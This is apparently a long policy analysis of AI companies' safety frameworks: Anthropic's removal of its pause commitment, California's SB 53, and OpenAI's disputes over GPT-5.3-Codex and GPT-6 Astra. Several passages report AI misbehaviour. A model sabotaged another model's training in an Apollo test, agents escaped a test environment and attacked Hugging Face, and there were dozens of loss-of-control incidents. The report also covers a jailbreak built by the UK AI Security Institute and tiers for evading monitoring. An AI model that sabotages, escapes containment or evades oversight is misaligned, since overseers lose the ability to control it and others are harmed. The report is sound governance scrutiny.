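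Numerical thresholds are probably more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whether it is safe. OpenAI's first framework had such a trigger for testing, a doubling of effective computing power. A false alarm under this kind of rule leads only to a few days of testing, so a company has less reason to dispute it than a rule that blocks a launch. Google could keep its broad wording and add a list of benchmarks, stating how large an increase on any of them would always require new tests. A release limit like xAI's would need more detail, including which versions of a model it covers, which edition of the test applies, and how far below the limit a score must be to allow for chance. The company would also have to write any exceptions into the text before it saw the model's score.

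## Anthropic removes its pause commitment, February 2026

On 24 February 2026, nine months after releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a 2023 statement on the British government's proposals, had called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Anthropic still lists situations in which it would delay a model, but they depend on how far ahead of its competitors it is and how careful those competitors are.

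### The promise in three versions

In version 1.0, Anthropic tied the pause to its tests for dangerous abilities. Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in the effective computing power used to train it, and every three months to catch other improvements. They designed the tests to give early warning. If a model triggered one, training would stop while staff investigated, unless Anthropic already had the next level of security in place.

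If Anthropic concluded that the test was too cautious, it would write a better one and update the policy before resuming training. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the new safeguards were ready. If it had already passed that level, staff would lock down the weights and senior leaders would decide whether to delete them.

Anthropic expected the safeguards for its next level to be "difficult, binding constraints". It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep their existing models.

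In version 2.0, Anthropic kept its promise to pause but thought it would rarely have to, because temporary measures could usually fill a gap in its safeguards. Anthropic ended the general promise in version 3.0.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What Anthropic wrote** | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the safeguards it recommends for the industry |
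| **When rivals' conduct matters** | In "a situation of extreme emergency" | When a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | In most cases, since Anthropic promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals are all careful |
| **What Anthropic must do to go ahead** | Consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Justify the decision in a Risk Report |

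### How the exception widened

In 2023, Anthropic's example of an emergency was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, which Anthropic's own AI might help prevent. Ordinary competition did not count as an emergency. In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not treat the danger of other companies' models as a reason to relax its own safeguards, since that could start a "race to the bottom".

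In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception, also in a footnote. It said it might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections, and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic did not include the exception in its list of that version's most notable changes, so readers who remembered the 2023 promise could easily have missed it.

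If a rival released a poorly protected model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to keep its own safeguards, while version 2.0 would have allowed it to lower them. Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to keep them again, because it promises ASL-3 protections for models with that capability whatever other developers do. The new policy therefore commits Anthropic more firmly to the safeguards it already has, but less firmly to those that more dangerous models would need.

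According to Williams and Freund, the GovAI researchers, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that the 2024 exception applied only if a rival had crossed a dangerous threshold or was about to, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross such a threshold first.

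### What Anthropic still promises

In version 3.0, Anthropic separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own plan covers four kinds of model:

- For a model that could help a novice make a known chemical or biological weapon, it will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.
- For a model that could help an expert team make a new and far deadlier weapon, it will apply protections of at least that strength to the likeliest routes to misuse.
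- For a model with enough access and independence to sabotage later safety work, it will report on the model's abilities and on how it monitors them.
- For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and examine the model's behaviour.

The industry recommendations are stricter. For example, Anthropic thinks a developer should have a strong argument, before going ahead with a model that could help make new weapons, that neither using the model nor stealing it would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security close to Level 4 on the research organisation RAND's scale, the level meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights. Ideally, Anthropic would like third parties to judge whether each developer's argument is good enough.

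Anthropic could therefore release such a model with ASL-3 security, which does not cover state programmes that target the company, while believing that the industry needs stronger security. It would have to disclose the gap. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic did not say whether it would pause if it failed to meet even its own plan.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of goals for improving its safeguards. One goal is to design a "regulatory ladder" of laws that become stricter as the risks grow. Anthropic can change the goals, but it wrote that it would try not to weaken one simply because it had failed to meet it. To check whether it had met its goal of outdoing outside jailbreakers, Anthropic built an automated system and compared the system's findings with those from bug bounties it ran between April and September 2026. It declared the goal met almost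 three months early. This suggests that a non-binding goal can still lead a company to act, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models. The report must also cover any internal model that poses significant extra risk, which includes any model that carries out large-scale research autonomously. Anthropic has to assess the overall danger and explain whether the benefits justify it, whereas a system card mainly reports on one new model. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models.

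Suppose 100 would-be attackers a year could get serious help from a Claude model, but 95 of them could get the same help from a competitor's. Claude helps 100 attackers in absolute terms, but its marginal contribution is the five who couldn't get that help from the competitor. Anthropic may cite the marginal figure as a reason to go ahead, but it still has to assess the absolute risk. If the absolute risk across the industry is high, it must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

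The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the marginal comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the trust must both approve the report. Under the old policy, Anthropic only had to consult or inform the trust.

Anthropic must use an outside reviewer only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader could not properly judge its conclusions. For now, "highly capable" means a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The reviewer, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives a nearly complete copy of the report and publishes a critique. Anthropic asks for the critique within 30 days but does not have to wait for it before deciding,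 and the reviewer cannot block a release.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended the high bar for compulsory review on the grounds that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and many of those have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might hope for donations from them. Anthropic was already trying out voluntary reviews, which is a sensible way to learn. But the same concern about independence applies to Anthropic's assessments of itself.

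### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix, Anthropic promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a highly capable model:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
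- **Its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost would be similar or lower, but it will not necessarily delay a release to do so.

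In the two-company game described earlier, a company earns more by shipping even when its rival waits. Anthropic is promising to give up that extra profit if it knows its rivals are being careful. If every leading developer made the same promise and could check on the others, they could all wait without falling behind.

That standard is hard to meet because developers reveal little about their unreleased models. A single careless or secretive competitor is enough to free Anthropic from its promise to delay, so the promise does not cover a close race in which nobody is sure how careful the others are. Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards when the company was unsure about Opus 4, but the appendix lets it go ahead when it is unsure about its rivals.

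Karnofsky described these promises more as a way to signal intentions than as a solution to the race between companies. Anthropic kept the appendix in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026.

### Anthropic's case for the change

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so it makes little sense for one company to promise an acceptable level of risk regardless of what the others do. The premise is true, but that premise alone does not justify weaker safeguards, because one careful developer still reduces the total risk unless its caution makes the rest of the industry more dangerous.

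Anthropic wrote that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

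Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Whether a lone pause would backfire depends on how long it lasts and who is close behind, and in Gan's model a lone lab's restraint still helps a little. Anthropic's conclusion holds only if the new leader is considerably less careful, which is plausible for some competitors but not obviously for all. Anthropic also does not treat every lone pause as self-defeating, since it stopped the general release of new frontier models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

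Anthropic also argued that it could not reach some levels of security alone. It cited a RAND report that describes Level 5 security, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends roughly Level 4 security for its most dangerous category of model, so RAND's statement about Level 5 does not show whether Anthropic could have met the lower standard.

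Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for the company to withstand state-backed attackers by then without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions that amounted to one. This was a serious practical problem, but it was also the situation Anthropic's promise was meant for. In 2023 the company had committed to pause whenever its progress "outstrips our ability to comply", so the difficulty of building a safeguard was supposed to be a reason to stop.

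### Pressure to find that a model was safe

Karnofsky also argued that the pause commitment made it harder to judge models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold for biological weapons or AI research, it might have to stop work, which would greatly harm the company and, in his view, do little to benefit the public. Staff therefore felt great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

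The pressure also affected planning. Staff had worked urgently towards ASL-3 because they could see how to reach it. The next level seemed so remote that they were choosing between projects that were unlikely to succeed and small improvements they hoped would be enough. Karnofsky wanted ambitious but achievable goals, just as a runner does better chasing a personal best than a world record.

Karnofsky was in a good position to notice this pressure, and admitting to it does not flatter the company. His claim that the pressure did no harm is harder to accept, because people inside a company have trouble detecting their own bias. Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 is some evidence for his claim, but caution would have been much harder if it had meant pausing for years.

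Anthropic could instead have addressed the bias by keeping the pause and asking an outside body to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. It would have had trouble finding a suitable body, but a dangerous result would still have led to a pause.

Anthropic and Karnofsky explained the timing differently. In its announcement, Anthropic emphasised unclear test results, a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that it could hardly meet alone. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, mainly to fix what looked like design flaws, and did not think the poor prospects for regulation were new.

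The long preparation makes it less likely that Anthropic changed the rule to suit a particular release. The change still fits the pattern of time inconsistency, because Anthropic loosened the promise as the sacrifice it required came closer. Competition was foreseeable in September 2023, when METR suggested that companies leave themselves room to continue if others rushed ahead. Anthropic is more likely to have learned something new about how ambiguous the tests would be. It had expected that when a model crossed a threshold, it would have strong evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act, but its biology results were still inconclusive nine months after it applied ASL-3 to Opus 4.

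### Whether staff had called the policy binding

In 2023, a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of AI companies, recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not follow the Sirens. Some told Habryka that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not withstand state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz, who collected these statements, argues that Anthropic benefited enormously from the impression the statements gave.

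Hubinger has since said that the comment described where the policy's lines were and did not mean that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, agreed that critics had read too much into it, but acknowledged that the original text and many staff statements, including some of Thomas's own, had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments. Thomas wrote that this showed poor judgement.

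Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but was responsible for letting people think otherwise. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before joining Anthropic, and had never meant them to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky consistently described a weaker commitment than other employees did.

Employees' private statements are hard to check, but Anthropic's public statements support Habryka's version. Anthropic told the British government that it was "unilaterally adopting" the policy and did not suggest that this depended on competitors. A footnote in the published 2023 text also ruled out using rivals' dangerous models as an excuse.

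### Copying, warning and honesty

Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so Williams and Freund worry that some will copy the retreat without adopting the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. Karnofsky thought there was little to lose, because no frontier company would have slowed down significantly on its own under such a policy. He hoped that good Risk Reports from Anthropic would put pressure on competitors to publish their own.

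Other companies have loosened their rules, but they did not need Anthropic's example to do so. OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before version 3.0. xAI dropped its numerical limits four months after version 3.0, but it had already been stretching them for nearly a year. Anthropic's decision probably made later retreats easier to defend, though this effect is hard to measure.

A pause might also have warned the public. Williams and Freund argue that stopping work would have been a credible sign of danger. Giving up revenue would have shown that the company believed its own warning. They expect much less attention for a Risk Report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk and still defends a release. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that, if no threshold could halt development, danger might rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

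Karnofsky expected the opposite reaction. He thought that while test results were still ambiguous, a lone pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He also thought the company would be more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown if it were winning. These are good reasons not to promise a pause at the first sign of danger, but weaker reasons to avoid pausing later, when the evidence is better. Karnofsky accepts that a lone pause could sometimes be right. He had written down the circumstances but not published them, so outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to them.

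Even some of the harshest critics agreed that Anthropic should not leave a promise in its policy that it did not intend to honour. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought the company should answer for having made the promise. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before a release forced the decision, but still considered it a broken promise.

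Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because they thought Anthropic was now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, the 2024 exception had already made its promise conditional, and Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections. They also valued the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before public release.

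They compare three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and pause, at the risk of falling behind. It could keep the promise but use its exception, which would tempt it to understate the danger its own models added. Or it could openly drop the promise and offer more transparency, which they prefer. But Version 3.0 does not remove the temptation to understate danger, because Anthropic can still defend a release by arguing that the model adds little. Requiring approval from the board and the trust makes this harder, but both are part of Anthropic's own governance.

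Williams and Freund also suggest ways Anthropic could have promised more without risking a long pause. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. They think the company should also campaign harder for regulation, since its own argument implies only collective action will work.

### A permitted revision of a real promise

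Anthropic did not breach its policy by changing it, because it had reserved the right to revise the text since 2023. Mowshowitz confirmed that the board had approved the new version. No public evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold without the required safeguards and rewrote the rule to cover it. In version 2.0, Anthropic had promised to record differences between versions in a changelog, but for the largest rewrite it wrote only two sentences and linked to its announcement. It gave no reason there for dropping radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks.

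Anthropic was doing more than correcting a false impression when it removed the commitment. In the policy's first year, it had written that it would pause, promised to prepare its finances for a pause, and refused in advance to use its rivals' dangerous models as an excuse. People who believed this had understood the policy correctly. The "false impression" description fits fairly well only after October 2024, when a footnote had made the promise conditional but many people still thought it was firm.

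The change was therefore permitted, but it withdrew a real promise. People who joined Anthropic or defended it because of that promise have a fair complaint, even if they think the new policy is better. Thomas accepts that the old policy played some part in recruitment.

Habryka and Mowshowitz now want Anthropic to call its plans intentions rather than commitments. This seems too sweeping for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic has already built and found affordable. But it is sensible to treat the promises to delay a highly capable model as intentions, because keeping one could cost Anthropic as much as the pause it decided not to promise.

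## OpenAI under California's law: GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers

Anthropic could drop its pause commitment without breaking any law because its Responsible Scaling Policy was voluntary. But since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Within six weeks, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking that law.

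### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the California Department of Technology describes as developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

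California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of these companies to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight systems. But the law does not specify where the thresholds should be or which safeguards are good enough, so a company could set its thresholds very high and still comply.

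When a company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, including the results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these in a system card, but must do so by the time of release. If the law had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was large enough to be covered, Google would probably have broken it by publishing the model card almost a month late.

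The company must review its framework every year and can change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could loosen a rule on the day it releases a model and publish the change and its reasons weeks later.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million per violation.

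An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that legislators removed that requirement. The state receives regular confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and the law protects employees who report violations. Otherwise, the attorney general has to find breaches through investigations or from what the companies publish.

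New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to Gallagher. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it, but is stricter about what a framework must contain. Signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as one that goes "beyond best practice" (METR, 2025). In principle, a company could not satisfy the code by faithfully following a weak framework, although someone would have to decide what counts as state of the art.

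### GPT-5.3-Codex and the rule on misalignment

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and can carry out long tasks with little help. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release as part of OpenAI's effort to regain its lead in AI coding.

GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive proof that the model reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one test, which involved attacking simulated computer networks, the model succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

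OpenAI prepared fairly thoroughly for misuse by customers. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, and required people who often used the riskiest features to verify their identity. But the UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak that, with up to 200 attempts, worked on 78% of its test requests. OpenAI still judged that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it expected to detect people who used jailbreaks.

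The Midas Project complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework calls for in large-scale internal deployment. Fortune (2026) describes these as protections meant to catch a model that is deceiving people or hiding its abilities. The framework calls for them because a model that is good at hacking might break out of the systems meant to contain it, even without a criminal directing it.

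OpenAI responded in a note near the end of the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression that safeguards will be required" for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity. It had meant to require them only when that level of cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, so by its own reading the safeguards were not required.

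Several critics thought the original rule was clear. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting it had not followed its plan, and added that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

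OpenAI had time to do so. In the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future", so it could have reread the rules for such a model then.

The evidence about autonomy was mixed. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its Safety Advisory Group and other staff judged that the model fell short. The model also failed every challenge in a set of multi-stage attacks designed by Irregular, an outside security company, which supports their judgement. But OpenAI thought the model's performance on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and an American government institute saw the model keep making progress on hard problems after tens of hours.

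OpenAI handled two uncertainties about GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. Because it could not rule out High cybersecurity ability, it assumed that the model had it. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but it took the lack of evidence as a reason to go ahead. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading of the rule.

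OpenAI said it did not have them. It had been monitoring internal use of its coding models for about five months, but it checked the records afterwards and could not stop an action in progress. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, but it thought the monitoring suggested that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to sabotage the training of another model. It scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. The model rarely deceived anyone without being told to, but Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument about autonomy rested largely on that inability.

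The critics have the better reading of the rule. OpenAI added a second condition, which it had not clearly written down, on the day the condition became useful. It is less certain that this broke the law, because a court might accept that the text was unclear. SB 53's good-faith exemption might protect OpenAI's statements about its compliance, but it does not cover a failure to comply.

OpenAI could have avoided the problem by amending its framework on the day of the release and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a possible violation was "especially embarrassing" because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. But an amendment would have made it obvious that OpenAI was loosening its rule, while a clarification let the company maintain that the rule had never changed. OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident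 it complied with SB 53.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

The Midas Project treated OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as legally binding in February. Since May 2026, however, the company's official framework under SB 53 has been its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

OpenAI's new framework omits the disputed rule on misalignment safeguards. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate" safeguards, and it covers internal use in only some cases. If OpenAI repeated the February release today, the attorney general would find it harder to argue that it had broken its legally required framework.

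The new framework divides risks into four categories and describes tiers of dangerous ability, with Tier 3 the most serious.

| Category | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Nearest Preparedness Framework ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Removes obstacles to carrying out attacks on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help | High and Critical |
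| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** | Helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat | High and Critical |
| **Loss of control** | Does long, complex work about as well as an expert, and can reliably evade detection | Surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion | None, though AI self-improvement overlaps |
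| **Harmful manipulation** | No tiers | No tiers | None |

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53 that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had not published a risk tier in any category for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards did not mention the tiers.

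OpenAI again said it was "confident" it complied. It told Fortune that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and it had tested the models under that framework and published the results.

OpenAI's framework did not commit the company to assigning every new model a tier in all four categories, although Forlini describes it that way. OpenAI set no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It said it would estimate risks with the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not explicitly promise to publish a tier number.

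The missing tier number makes little practical difference for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and that threshold is worded similarly to Tier 3, so a careful reader can match them. The same is true of biological weapons. If these were the only gaps, the allegation would be largely about labels.

The missing tier for loss of control is much harder to excuse. The Preparedness Framework has no matching category, so its ratings can't substitute for the tier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on alignment, and OpenAI revised it six days after publication to explain more of the limits of its tests. But a reader still can't tell whether OpenAI thinks Astra can reliably evade detection, which is the main question in Tier 2.

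SB 53 separately requires a company to summarize the assessments it makes under its framework, and their results. If OpenAI had decided which loss-of-control tier Astra belonged in, it should have published a summary of that decision. If it had not, it should be able to explain why using the tiers was not "appropriate and practicable" for its most capable model. OpenAI's general statement of confidence contains neither such a summary nor such an explanation.

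Competition is a poor explanation for this omission, because OpenAI could have added the tiers to the system cards in a few lines without delaying a launch. But a public Tier 2 rating for loss of control would have been awkward so soon after OpenAI's models had hacked another company.

### The attorney general sues under other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did not appear to have sought an SB 53 penalty over either allegation by early December 2026. In February, his office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Investigations can take months, so the apparent lack of penalty action is weak evidence about who is right.

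Bonta did sue OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law before it passed, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

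Bonta opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, Bonta sued under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and failing "to comply with its own internal policies". It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI,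 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled the company out over a problem found at every major AI laboratory. He also said that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

These are still allegations. If the suit succeeds, it would show that a company can be liable for breaking public assurances that SB 53 does not cover. The state is asking each of two defendants for $2,500 per proven violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each of a million misled customers as a violation, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which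 could cost it more than the penalties.

### One million dollars and a week of revenue

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly running at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026, according to Gallagher. At that rate, the company would take in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

A week's delay would cost Anthropic less than $385 million, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. Some would buy the new model a week later, and the company would save the cost of running it in the meantime. The loss would come from customers who chose a rival, or who would have spent more if the new model had been available.

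Suppose a week's delay cost the company 2% of a week's revenue, and half of the lost revenue would have gone on computing and other expenses. The company would lose about $3.9 million in profit, almost four times the maximum fine for one violation. If it thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught and fined, the expected penalty would be $250,000. On these figures, the fine alone would not be enough to make the company wait.

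The attorney general could allege several violations at once, but even ten maximum fines would total only $10 million. A finding that a company broke a safety law might do far more damage, particularly with business customers and in later lawsuits. That may be why OpenAI disputed the allegations even though the potential fines were so small.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, suggesting that the law would require every company to explain how it assesses and reduces risk. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, keeping them separate from the voluntary promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

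Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. It defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's promise to keep its ASL-3 protections is in the voluntary policy, so if Gallagher is right, Anthropic could break it without violating the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow.

A company may reasonably keep two documents so that it can try ambitious safeguards without risking a lawsuit every time an experiment fails. Anthropic had already found several minor lapses in its own compliance, and it might have published fewer of them if each could have led to a fine. But the promises people care about most are then the hardest for the state to enforce.

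The voluntary policy is still partly subject to the law despite the separation. SB 53 bans misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever a developer makes them. If Anthropic announced that it had applied ASL-3 safeguards when it knew it had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Anthropic would face much less legal risk if it openly announced that it was dropping the safeguards.

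### Does legal force weaken promises?

Gallagher argues that if even Anthropic treats a binding law as a reason to minimise its commitments, other companies will do the same. OpenAI's conduct gives this some support. Three months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a specific rule, OpenAI published a legal framework without that rule. xAI's numerical limits lasted six months after SB 53 made them enforceable.

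Neither case proves that the law was the cause. OpenAI also wanted a document that would satisfy the EU code, and xAI had reissued its limits specifically to comply with SB 53, which a company trying to avoid legal commitments would be unlikely to do. Companies had also been loosening their promises before California passed SB 53. OpenAI added its competitor clause five months earlier, and Karnofsky had been pushing for changes to Anthropic's policy since February 2025. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from its voluntary document, which was already separate from its legal one.

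OpenAI's legal document is also stricter than its voluntary one in some respects. It has no competitor clause, and it covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers those that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries. It was also OpenAI's first framework to include loss of control as a category, and the Midas Project's complaint was about a tier missing from that category.

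The law has probably affected where companies put their detailed promises more than whether they make them. Anthropic and OpenAI both kept longer voluntary policies and wrote more flexible documents for the state. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules but sets few standards for those rules gives them a reason to do this. A larger fine would strengthen that incentive unless the state also set minimum requirements.

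Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, has defended SB 53's lack of detail, arguing that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write technical rules, but points to a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would set outcomes and license private bodies to work out how to achieve them. No such body exists yet. In the meantime, California could set requirements that would not become outdated quickly, such as making companies publish a rating in every risk category they define and publish any change to a framework before the release that relies on it.

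## OpenAI delays and then releases GPT-6 Astra, August to November 2026

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, in August 2026 and withheld the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September, although California's fines gave it little reason to hold a model back. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical under its Preparedness Framework. The company had not written the safeguards for that level in 2025, so it had to work out what its rule required while preparing the model for sale.

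### From the Hugging Face incident to the release

OpenAI had two warnings in July. It had let a limited group of staff use a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

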